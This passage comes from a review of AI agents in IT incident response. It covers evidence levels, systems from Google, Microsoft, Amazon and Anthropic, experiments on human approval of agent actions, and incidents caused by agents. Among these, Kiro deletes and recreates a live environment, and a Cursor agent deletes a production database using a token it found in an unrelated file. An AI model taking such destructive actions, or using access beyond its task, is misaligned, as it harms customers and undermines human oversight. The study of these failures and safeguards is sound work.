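| E4 | Controlled comparison in production | Whether recovery improves, and with what side effects | Narya |

A company can gather E2 evidence from its ticket archive without risk to customers. But a replayed incident is tidier than a live one, because engineers have already decided that it was real and collected its alerts. E3 evidence comes from real use, but engineers might read an agent's summary in every incident and still take just as long to restore the service.

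A grade applies only to the part of a system that the researchers tested. RCACopilot's data collector, for example, runs in production, but that is not live evidence for the diagnoses its language model made offline. Researchers tested FLASH, which diagnoses recurring incidents, on 250 production incidents, but they used prepared answers in place of the output from its diagnostic tools.

Twelve of the 22 systems have some E3 evidence, mostly for advice or investigation, and none has E4 evidence. The evidence is thinner for the two systems that make changes, STRATUS and Nissist. STRATUS has only benchmark results. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps that its tools support, and hands the rest to an engineer. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, but did not analyse rollbacks.

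Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is less evidence for agents with more authority. A company can measure the effect of an agent's repairs only by letting it make them on a live system, where its mistakes affect customers. Advice is safer to test because an engineer can ignore it. In the research they reviewed, only Narya reached E4, and it was allowed to take only a few actions.

### Google's measured results

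Google's Incident Hypothesis tool gives the on-call engineer one probable cause, based on telemetry, runbooks and similar past incidents, and suggests how to check it. The engineer does the rest. Google has enough incidents to run controlled comparisons, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the tool reduced mean time to mitigate by 10% in an A/B test, which compared incidents handled with and without it.

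None of the 22 audited systems has evidence this strong. The test still falls short of E4 because the paper does not report side effects, such as harmful repairs based on a wrong hypothesis. It also omits the number of incidents and the margin of error.

If mitigation normally takes an hour, a 10% reduction saves six minutes. Better diagnosis alone can shorten only the time spent looking for the cause. If that takes 20 minutes of the hour, an instant, perfect diagnosis would save at most a third of the time. The engineer would still need the other 40 minutes to reach a laptop, carry out the mitigation and wait for the service to recover.

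Few managed service providers could detect a 10% improvement in mitigation time from their own records. If mitigation times vary as widely as in an exponential distribution, a trial would need about 1,400 incidents with the tool and 1,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A provider with 20 serious incidents a month would need almost 12 years to collect that many.

Google reports a larger gain from its Investigation Dashboards, which collect the relevant graphs, past incidents and runbook steps on one page. The dashboards also run automatic checks, including more than a hundred that Google's product teams wrote for their own services. Mean time to mitigate fell by about 44% for "supported incidents", a term the paper does not define. If the dashboards supported a quarter of all incidents, and those incidents would otherwise have taken as long as the rest, the overall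 average would fall by 11%.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how they measured the 44%. If they compared supported incidents with unsupported ones, part of the difference could have existed already, because teams tend to write checks for faults they know well. They also report that machine-learning detection increased the dashboards' findings by 195%, but they do not say how many of the extra findings were useful.

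Another Google system, Detectr, looks for outages that telemetry misses. It groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums, and reports clusters that look like a single fault. Google estimates that earlier detection has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total. The paper does not give the number of outages or false alarms behind this estimate.

### AI Operator and its missing outcome figure

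Google lets its AI Operator agent repair minor incidents alone, and the agent has handled thousands of incidents overall. When an alert arrives, it runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar cases, and it can start more agents for deeper analysis. It keeps each step short because a model with a long investigation in its context may lose track of the facts or invent new ones. Engineers can watch its reasoning and comment on any step.

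A separate safety gateway checks each repair before it starts, even for the minor incidents that need no engineer's approval.

The paper gives no outcome figures for the autonomous repairs, such as how many worked, how many made matters worse, or how much time they saved. The 10% and 44% reductions come from tools that help human engineers, so they are not evidence for letting an agent act alone.

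Google measures AI Operator's accuracy internally by testing it every night on recent incidents for which engineers have confirmed the right mitigation. The agent's answer counts as correct only if every detail matches, including which program to roll back and to which version. A second language model grades the agent's reasoning and, when the agent fails, can file a bug report with a plan for improving the agent. An agent needs a sustained record of success on these tests before Google gives it more authority.

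This standard is strict, but it measures whether the agent agrees with engineers, not whether the service recovers. Suppose an engineer restarted the payment service and the restart became the confirmed answer. An agent that proposed rolling back the faulty release would score zero, even though the rollback removes the cause. Google could also publish how often incidents return after an autonomous repair.

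### SuperDRI and its map of past incidents

Microsoft's SuperDRI helps engineers who run cloud databases. Zhu and colleagues had it learn from more than 1,300 old incident tickets instead of the databases' written troubleshooting guides, which take a lot of work to maintain and often omit rare faults. The tickets contain engineers' notes, the queries they ran, the results, and how each incident ended.

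A group of language-model agents extracts the problems and actions from each ticket and links them in a map. A link can show that one problem causes another, that an action resolves a problem, or that one action usually leads to the next. The program merges entries that mean the same thing, so it can add new incidents without rebuilding the map. The map now has more than 10,000 entries, and 80–90% of the actions are queries.

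During an incident, one agent summarises what it knows and retrieves the most relevant part of the map. Another chooses the most promising action, which is usually a query. A third writes the query for the right database cluster, corrects it if it fails, and reports the finding. If no action looks suitable, the agents search another part of the map. Engineers can correct the map, and the next investigation uses the correction.

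The researchers tested SuperDRI on 61 incidents left out of the map, and it reached a mitigation in more than 90% of them. Its queries only read data, so it presumably identified a suitable repair rather than restoring the service itself. With only 61 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. SuperDRI also matched an average of 2.39 expert actions per incident, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many actions the experts took.

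Microsoft's deployment of SuperDRI is E3 evidence that people use it, but the 90% figure comes from past incidents and is E2. The method also depends on a large archive of similar cases. A managed service provider may have thousands of tickets, but they are spread over many clients with different systems. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a procedure that once worked can become unsafe after a system changes.

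### What the Kiro team lets its agent do

Amazon's Kiro team used an agent to diagnose a stalled AI model in under 14 minutes. The agent runs on the same command-line tool that Kiro sells, and Somarouthu says the team added only text files and connections to its logs, tickets and cloud accounts. The files include 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. The agent reads an index and opens only the playbook that fits the ticket, because loading them all would fill its context window with instructions for other alarms.

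When a judgement is ambiguous, the system asks models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. This is probably safer than asking one model repeatedly, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Models from different companies can still make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right.

Somarouthu describes an alarm that seemed to show a new AI model had run out of capacity everywhere. The agent used request records to match each error to the servers that had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers. It proposed uneven limits on the groups as a possible cause, and checking this exposed a bug in another service. An engineer could have found the same thing, but probably wouldn't have tried on a weekend night across dozens of cloud accounts.

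The team still does not give the agent write access to its cloud accounts. The on-call engineer makes the final decision, which in the case of the stalled model was whether to escalate the problem or treat it as a software bug. The agent can draft new playbooks, but engineers review them.

The limits on the agent's access are better evidence of its safety than the fact that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. At that rate, about six calls in a 200-call investigation would do something else. Posting findings to a ticket can do little harm, but a single bad change to a live system can cause an outage.

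The agent also stores each correction from an engineer, which is loaded into every later session. This process has failed at least once, when the program that captured lessons accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson is worse than a single wrong diagnosis because it can mislead every later investigation. Zhao and colleagues found no study showing that such memory reduces the resources needed to resolve a repeated incident. Somarouthu describes a plausible way to achieve this but does not measure the effect.

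### Where Claude helps and where it misleads

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, uses Claude when the company's Claude models go down. In his conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he says that Claude does not fix incidents by itself and points out that his team is still hiring. He finds it "superhuman" at gathering evidence but unreliable at working out what the evidence means.

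Palcuie's best example of evidence gathering comes from New Year's Eve, when errors increased on Claude Opus 4.5. Claude queried the server records and found a bug in the code that processes images. The code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude looked at the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them, and all had started that evening. Claude then found that these were among roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that the cause was fraud. He says he would have recorded a software bug and not called the team that handles abuse.

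His main example of failure involves a cache. As a language model generates text, its servers save their calculations for the earlier text so that they don't have to repeat them. If the servers lose this cache, they must process whole prompts again. On a graph, requests roughly double when the errors appear. The lost cache caused the extra requests, but Claude repeatedly concluded from the graph that traffic had increased and that Anthropic needed more servers.

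Palcuie has corrected this mistake six or seven times. A written note helps Claude with this fault, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations. New team members may also believe the explanation because they have not seen the fault before. One way to test it would be to count user requests separately from requests between servers. If users are sending no more than usual, the extra work must come from inside the system, as it does when the checkout service retries its payment calls.

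The Kiro investigation shows that an agent can correctly rule out capacity as the cause of a fault when the records allow a direct comparison. Palcuie describes another way to test an explanation, for faults that may come from a recent change. Claude quickly lists the changes made around the time an incident began, but tends to announce a root cause when it has found only three possible causes. If rollbacks are easy, an engineer can undo the most likely change and see whether the errors stop.

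Wrong explanations may also waste more time than right ones save. Beth Adele Long, an incident specialist quoted in Salter's *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (2026), argues that bad AI predictions harm engineers' performance much more than good ones improve it. If a right hypothesis saved ten minutes and a wrong one wasted 30, for example, the agent would have to be right 75% of the time to break even. Long favours giving agents read-only access during incidents, because write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous.

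Palcuie also has Claude draft his team's post-incident reports. The drafts read well but tend to give only one root cause. Claude lacks context about the system's history, such as why nobody tested a backup database. The team therefore tells it to mark every uncertain point, and engineers must resolve them all before the report becomes official. Palcuie gave the talk in March 2026, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

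### Repairs that wait for a human

Anthropic's *Claude on call* is a later, more enthusiastic account by a different engineer. It describes Claude as the first responder when the systems that build and test Anthropic's code fail. Claude reads the alerts, follows written rules to decide whether to page the on-call engineer, and sends other agents to check logs, measurements and recent changes. The median time to its first analysis is 14 minutes, and its fastest reports have identified the cause within four minutes.

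In one incident, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning, and it judged the setting safe to switch off. An engineer switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. More often, Claude proposes a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews and releases.

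The two accounts are compatible because a company can accept more wrong diagnoses in a test system, where a fault mainly delays Anthropic's own engineers, than in the servers Palcuie looks after, where a fault affects customers. The later account also covers only speed. It does not report how often the first analysis was right or how long incidents lasted before Claude took over. Anthropic offers customers who want a similar agent a setup kit, which requires a paid plan.

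LaunchDarkly sells controls for software releases and AI agents. Its *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes a similar arrangement with three agents. The first investigates an alert and writes a repair plan if it is at least moderately confident that the incident is real. The second checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, and can rewrite the plan or pass it to a human. If the second agent approves the plan, the third writes the code change and asks the on-call engineer to review it.

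No system in Zhao and colleagues' audit acted with human approval, but Google, Anthropic and LaunchDarkly all use some form of this approach, so company practice seems to be ahead of published research. But approving an emergency repair is harder than reviewing a code change. A code reviewer can usually take time to read the change and run tests, while an engineer approving a database failover at 3 a.m. may have a few minutes and only the agent's account of the evidence.

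### What managed service providers claim

Managed service providers have published few outcome figures for their agents. Kyndryl, which plans to deploy agents at Toyota Finance, has published some. According to PR Times' *Kyndryl Unveils Agentic AI Capabilities to Prevent IT Outages and Accelerate Recovery* (2026), a summary of the company's own press release from May, the Kyndryl Bridge platform saves $3 billion a year and has used data from 200,000 devices to shorten root-cause analysis from weeks to hours.

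The savings must come from Kyndryl's existing platform, which also includes older kinds of automation, because the company was only just announcing the new agents. Cutting an analysis from weeks to hours has little effect on how long customers wait, because engineers have usually restored the service long before a weeks-long analysis ends. A faster analysis could still prevent a repeat of the incident, but Kyndryl would have to report how often incidents recur to show that.

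Kyndryl also has a commercial reason to describe its customers as unprepared, because it sells a service that assesses their rules and workflows. Kyndryl (2026) cites its own survey, in which more than two-thirds of organisations were investing heavily in AI but nearly half struggled to get meaningful returns, and blames outdated rules and workflows. This may be right, but the survey does not show that customers who buy the assessment get better returns.

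Smaller providers mostly report using AI for routine work. *10 AI Use Cases Driving Real MSP Productivity Gains Right Now* (Fairfield, 2026) lists ticket triage, call handling, and setting up new customers and staff among the main uses. Triage agents sort tickets, send them to the right person, and resolve some early. This is a sensible place to start, because a misrouted password request does little harm and someone soon notices the mistake.

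The financial benefit is less clear. Rania Succar, chief executive of Kaseya, which sells software to managed service providers, says that everyone is trying AI but that providers "are struggling to make a difference to their bottom line" (Fairfield, 2026, *Kaseya Expands Agentic IT Platform With MCP Servers, AI Skills*). Kaseya was launching tools meant to solve this problem, so Succar had an interest in emphasising it. Still, the remark is some evidence against the idea that agents have already made providers much more efficient.

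IBM, which also sells managed services, is sceptical of the industry's figures. Its *Application management services transformation* says most claims about AI performance depend on "golden paths", workflows in which every step goes as expected. Real incidents often involve several systems, inconsistent data and people who do unexpected things. A provider that tests its agent only on password resets that follow the standard steps will therefore overestimate how well it handles everything else.

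Independent rankings do not necessarily solve this problem. HFS Research's *HFS Horizons* (2026) compares companies that offer services built on AI agents. To be included, a provider must submit case studies, and providers will naturally submit their successes. IBM distributes an excerpt of the report, as companies commonly do to market favourable rankings.

### Selected cases and missing comparisons

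Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes an incident in which the company's AI assistant found the root cause 3.5 times as fast as the human engineers working alongside it. The comparison is fair in that both worked on the same incident, but a single success is weak evidence even if every detail is true. Grafana Labs also sells the assistant and chose which incident to write about.

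Chance alone can easily produce such a result. If an assistant and a team of engineers were equally fast on average, and their times varied independently according to an exponential distribution, the assistant would still be at least 3.5 times as fast in 22% of incidents. Over ten incidents, there would be a 92% chance of at least one such case, which the vendor could then publish. Grafana Labs may have chosen its example differently, but readers can't tell without the results of all the incidents.

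Comparisons between groups of incidents can also mislead. Suppose a provider has 100 incidents a month. Forty are simple and take 20 minutes each, and 60 are hard and take 80 minutes each. The provider gives the simple ones to an agent, which also takes 20 minutes each. It can then truthfully report that its agent resolves incidents in 75% less time than its engineers, even though the average customer waits as long as before. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many incidents an agent could have attempted, how many it did attempt, and how often humans had to step in.

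Operators' accounts still have some value despite these problems. An account like Somarouthu's can show that an agent is capable of something, such as tracing errors to two groups of servers in the middle of the night. When people have a stake in the product, their reports of failure are more credible than their reports of success, so Palcuie's account of the lost cache deserves particular weight. But readers cannot tell from either kind of account how often an agent succeeds or fails.

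A managed service provider could measure this for its most common work by randomly assigning half of its level 1 tickets to an agent and comparing how long customers wait and how many tickets they reopen. At 5,000 tickets a month, it would take less than three weeks to collect the 2,800 needed to detect a 10% difference in waiting time. The result would apply to problems such as forgotten passwords and frozen programs, but not to database failovers.

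For serious incidents, Zhao and colleagues suggest running the agent in shadow mode, where it investigates live incidents but cannot change anything. If engineers finish their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's, the provider can compare the two fairly. The provider can also count how often the agent would have chosen a harmful repair, as far as engineers can judge afterwards. If a repair looks safe in shadow mode, the next step is to let the agent try it on a small part of the live system, with a way to undo it.

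## Studies of the engineers who work with agents

Most agents in live service still depend on an engineer to read the diagnosis, approve the repair, or take over when the agent stops without resolving the incident. Studies of people who supervise agents suggest that they are often wrong, especially when they have to approve many routine requests in a row. The simplest form of the threshold rule, however, assumes that the engineer is always right.

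### Trusted diagnoses and doubted repairs

*ARGUS* tested its agent with one company's on-call team. The researchers caused ten faults in a test system, such as a full disk and a release that named a nonexistent image (the packaged program that Kubernetes runs). For each fault, the agent wrote a report with a diagnosis and recommended fixes. The researchers then showed some of the reports to six engineers and interviewed them. One engineer handled about 30 incidents a month, another had joined the company three months earlier, and a third now saw only the aftermath of incidents.

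All six engineers relied on the diagnosis to form a first hypothesis, and all six questioned the recommended fixes. "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it," one said. The reports' scores only partly support this distinction. The diagnosis was fully correct in eight cases and partly correct in two. The fixes were fully usable in seven cases, partly usable in one and unusable in two. In one of the failures, the agent told the engineer to look for the missing image in Amazon's registry, although it came from Docker Hub.

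Two raters scored the reports, and a practising on-call engineer settled their disagreements. The engineer also lowered four scores where both raters had given full marks. In one case the agent had recommended checking the connection to a password store, though no evidence pointed to one. Some bad advice is apparently hard to recognise without operating experience, so it matters who approves a repair.

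The engineers' trust in the diagnoses may be riskier than their doubts about the fixes. In a real incident at the company, the agent correctly reported that the system could not fetch an image. A clean-up policy at Amazon had deleted the image, but the agent had no access to Amazon's records, and its report did not indicate that any information was missing. One engineer read in a report that an image was missing, skipped the usual Kubernetes checks and went straight to Amazon's console. Skipping the checks saves time if the diagnosis is right, but they might reveal that it is wrong.

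The engineers estimated that the agent saved them 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system, but only two to five on routine Kubernetes faults. The people who gain most from a diagnosis are therefore often the least able to check it. Four of the six engineers also found the reports too dense to read during an incident, which makes checking even less likely.

These interviews record what engineers said about written reports, and they might act differently during a live incident at night. Their own organisation developed the tool, so they may have judged it more favourably. Even so, none of them proposed full autonomy. They wanted to start with a short list of permitted commands and add changes that can only restrict access, with a human approving each action.

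### Nissist's speed test

*Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier Microsoft trial that measured performance instead of opinions. Twenty on-call engineers, some of them new hires, each worked through five incidents. They resolved some with the Nissist agent and the rest by hand, with each method used equally often for every incident. The agent reduced the time to mitigate by 98.9% for simple incidents and 94.9% for hard ones. It resolved 77% of the simple incidents and 53% of the hard ones without human intervention.

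If a simple incident took 30 minutes by hand, a 98.9% reduction would leave about 20 seconds. An engineer could hardly read the evidence in that time, let alone question it. The trial therefore shows how quickly a program can follow a written guide, but it offers little evidence on whether engineers would notice a wrong step. Testing that would have required planting some wrong suggestions and counting how many the engineers accepted.

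The success rates are also hard to reconcile with the design, which should have produced 50 attempts with Nissist. The smallest counts that fit the exact percentages are 44 out of 57 and 10 out of 19, or 76 attempts in total. An and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue means that people who receive too many alerts pay less attention to each one, including the serious ones. Automation bias means accepting a machine's answer without checking it. An agent that filters alerts can reduce alert fatigue but worsen automation bias, because people have little reason to check an agent that is usually right. Suppose an engineer reviews ten proposed repairs a week. If 5% are wrong, the engineer sees a wrong one every two weeks on average. If a better model reduces the share to 1%, the engineer sees one every ten weeks on average, and may have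 stopped checking by then.

There is little measured evidence of either problem among on-call engineers who work with agents. The ARGUS and Nissist studies did not test for them. Palcuie said that new colleagues believe Claude's wrong capacity diagnosis, but this is one person's observation. The closest measurements come from software developers who approve coding agents' actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among users of the company's coding agent, who accepted 93% of its permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. But people may also reject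 a safe plan because they want something different.

Developers admit to some inattention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate their own diligence, but if these answers are accurate, fatigue may be less of a problem for database failovers than for routine commands.

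Inattention also appears in accounts of accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine without showing what the script does. Because the paper covers only mishaps, these numbers don't show how often approval fails.

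Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to computer security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. The same is probably true of approval requests, which also interrupt a task and are usually harmless. The effect is less clear for serious incidents, where an engineer may get one request in a night and is accountable for the result.

### Experiments on approving agents' actions

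Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't. In the largest, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing, so some of this decline could reflect differences between the testers. For example, those who saw the most requests may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

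An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked only 89.6%. Anthropic sells the automated check. The testers were not working on their own systems and had little to lose, so an engineer who could take down a client's payroll would presumably be more careful.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

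In a second group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the human. It referred all seven excessive actions, but people still approved 46% of them. An agent can therefore escalate at the right moments and still do the wrong thing because the human approves it. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. For instance, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many would not consider a mistake.

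A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group did worst, blocking only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. A human had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Participants may have felt protected by their rules and become less careful, although Yan did not test this explanation. A client that tells its provider to "ask first" about everything may make the same mistake.

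In the third experiment, volunteers could recognize an unsafe request only if they knew what the agent had done earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send a file to the auditor, an approved recipient, but several steps earlier it filled that file with raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. When shown a short description, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When shown the full history, arranged to show the consequences of the action, they approved 24.2%, but the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

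| Experiment | What reviewers saw | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary permission requests | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | Plain description of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Full history and consequences | Half | 75.8% |

The three experiments differ too much to compare directly, but reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest. This is a concern for IT operations, where most proposed repairs should be sound. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. None of the experiments used on-call engineers, who know their systems better than these participants did but may have just been woken up.

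The value of a human check depends heavily on these rates. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 repairs, 50 of them harmful, and each review costs $50 of an engineer's time. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful repairs stops about seven, at a cost of more than $7,000 each, while one who catches 75.8% stops about 38, at roughly $1,300 each. At either rate, the reviews would cost more than they save if each harmful repair were a wrong restart costing $500, but would save money if each were a wrong failover costing $50,000.

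Reviewers also reject sound repairs. The volunteers who saw the full history turned down 14% of the legitimate requests. At that rate, the engineer would reject about 135 of the 950 sound repairs, and customers would wait longer for the affected services to recover.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, despite its testers' poor performance. The recommendation is consistent with that result if engineers review a few important changes carefully instead of hundreds of routine ones. Automated checks also make mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped.

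### The dispute over manual skill

Careful review requires knowledge, which engineers have traditionally gained by fixing problems themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines this knowledge. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but loses the routine practice that would help handle them.

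Incident agents fit this description closely. If an agent such as Google's AI Operator handles minor incidents alone, an engineer might go months without doing a simple rollback and then have to take over an outage that the agent has already failed to resolve.

Palcuie worries about this for several reasons. Senior engineers are good at handling incidents because they have been through many, and someone who only approves Claude's rollback may learn little from it. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they would have practised on. Claude also now drafts the post-incident reports, which Palcuie used to assign to junior engineers so that they would learn how the system works.

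Palcuie also worries that agents could weaken the incentive to fix underlying faults. Reliability teams have traditionally kept their on-call groups small, so that the people woken by a fault are also the ones who can remove its cause. If an agent restarts the payment service every night to work around a memory leak, nobody is woken, and the leak may remain for months. Even so, he wants agents to take over routine repairs, because on-call work disrupts people's sleep and takes attention they could put into prevention. He says he has not resolved this conflict.

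Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree, calling it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that cannot scale. Their main reason is that AI coding tools could quadruple the number of code changes at Google, and engineers who tried to review every line would tire and start approving changes without reading them. They want engineers to set limits for agents, review designs and policies, and prepare the examples used to test agents.

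The approval experiments support part of this argument, since people who review a long series of small actions miss most of the dangerous ones. But Google's alternative also depends on engineers having experience running the systems. After each incident, software suggests a mitigation, and an engineer accepts, changes or rejects it. Google uses these decisions as the correct answers when it tests AI Operator. An engineer with little practice might accept a wrong suggestion, and Google would then test its agent against that mistake. Google also lets engineers halt all agent actions during catastrophic outages, and someone then has to run the systems without the agents.

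A provider could try to preserve knowledge in writing instead. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) studied a team of eight on-call engineers at Amazon's cloud division over 17 weeks and 232 tickets. In the first phase, an agent posted an initial assessment on each ticket. In the second, it also compared that assessment with the eventual solution and suggested runbook changes, which engineers reviewed.

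The engineers liked the system, but the measured benefit is unclear. The ticket-weighted average time that automatic alarms stayed open rose from 4.2 days in the first phase to 4.7 in the second. The runbook grew by 23% during the first phase, before the agent started suggesting changes, so its suggestions cannot explain that growth. The study had no control group and did not test whether engineers learned anything from reviewing the changes. Such learning matters because a better runbook is of limited use in an incident that nobody has seen before.

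A company could help settle the dispute by randomly assigning some engineers to handle a share of routine incidents by hand, while others leave them all to the agent and work on its limits and tests. After a year, both groups would face the same simulated outages, some with the agent switched off and some in which it gives a convincing but wrong diagnosis. The company would measure how long each group takes to restore service, how many harmful repairs it makes, and how often it accepts the wrong diagnosis. Google's position would look much stronger if the groups did equally well, but if the engineers with manual practice did clearly better, Bainbridge's warning would apply to incident agents too.

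Even then, the benefits of practice would have to outweigh the time it takes. If an engineer handles two incidents a month by hand and each takes 20 minutes longer than it would with the agent, customers lose 40 minutes of service a month. Practice would have to shorten the harder incidents by at least that much in total. Drills on a test system would avoid this loss but still take up engineers' time. Whether practice is worthwhile could also change as agents improve, so a company should track how many incidents still need a human to take over and how much of its total downtime they cause. If a few takeovers account for most of the downtime, manual skill is still valuable even though engineers rarely use it.

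## Outages and data losses attributed to agents

Agents have deleted live systems and customer data at real businesses. In the best-documented cases, the agent was a coding tool, but a monitoring agent with the same access could do the same damage.

### The Kiro outage and Amazon's reply

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services customers lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage had lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had caused it.

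The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, summarising the newspaper's account, reports that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources and settings the service runs on. This can be a sensible way to clear up a faulty configuration on a test system, but on a live system it leaves customers without service until the rebuild is finished. The sources said AWS gave the tool the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

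Amazon blamed the failure on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the same failure could have happened with any developer tool or a manual command, that it affected only one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default.

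In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The broad permissions are a good candidate for the root cause, since they existed before Kiro started work and narrower ones would have blocked the deletion. They explain why the deletion succeeded, but not why Kiro attempted it or why nobody stopped it. Amazon has not said whether the engineer had switched off the authorisation requests or approved this one. Its internal report might answer this, but Amazon never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

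The accounts imply different remedies. If the only fault was a misconfigured role, Amazon should correct the role and can give people and agents the same permissions. If the agent's choice was also a fault, an agent needs narrower permissions than the engineer who starts it, even when the engineer's permissions are correct. A senior engineer may need permission to delete an environment, but might use it only once a year, after asking colleagues. Under the first remedy, an agent working for that engineer could still delete one at any time without asking anyone.

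Amazon trained staff and made peer review mandatory for production access. The review requirement, its main new safeguard, fits both accounts. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison. It argued that a person could have made the same mistake, but didn't address how often people and agents would each make it. If engineers wrongly deleted a live environment once in 100,000 changes and agents did so once in 5,000, agents with the same permission would cause 20 times as many wrongful deletions over the same number of changes.

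Permissions matter a great deal, though. The Kiro team's incident agent runs on the same tool, but it has no write access, so it could not have deleted anything in the team's cloud accounts.

Amazon and the newspaper's anonymous sources both have an interest in how the outage is explained. Amazon sells Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers wanted 80% of employees to use it weekly. Some of the sources may have resented that pressure. The sources also described a second outage, in which engineers let Amazon Q Developer, another coding assistant, resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out a failure in an internal system.

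### Bad advice and a retail outage

An agent can contribute to an outage without having write access. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It has not said which incident this was, and it again attributed the incident to user error, which its systems had allowed to spread too far.

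Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents over several months, but someone removed the reference before managers were due to meet to discuss the document. Amazon says that no AI-written code was involved and that the newspaper has corrected some of its claims.

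Even by Amazon's account, this failure occurred at the lowest level of authority, where an agent only gives advice. Incident agents that read old runbooks carry the same risk.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent found mismatched login details and, on its own initiative, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

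The agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old, because Railway kept the newer ones on the same volume as the database.

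On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

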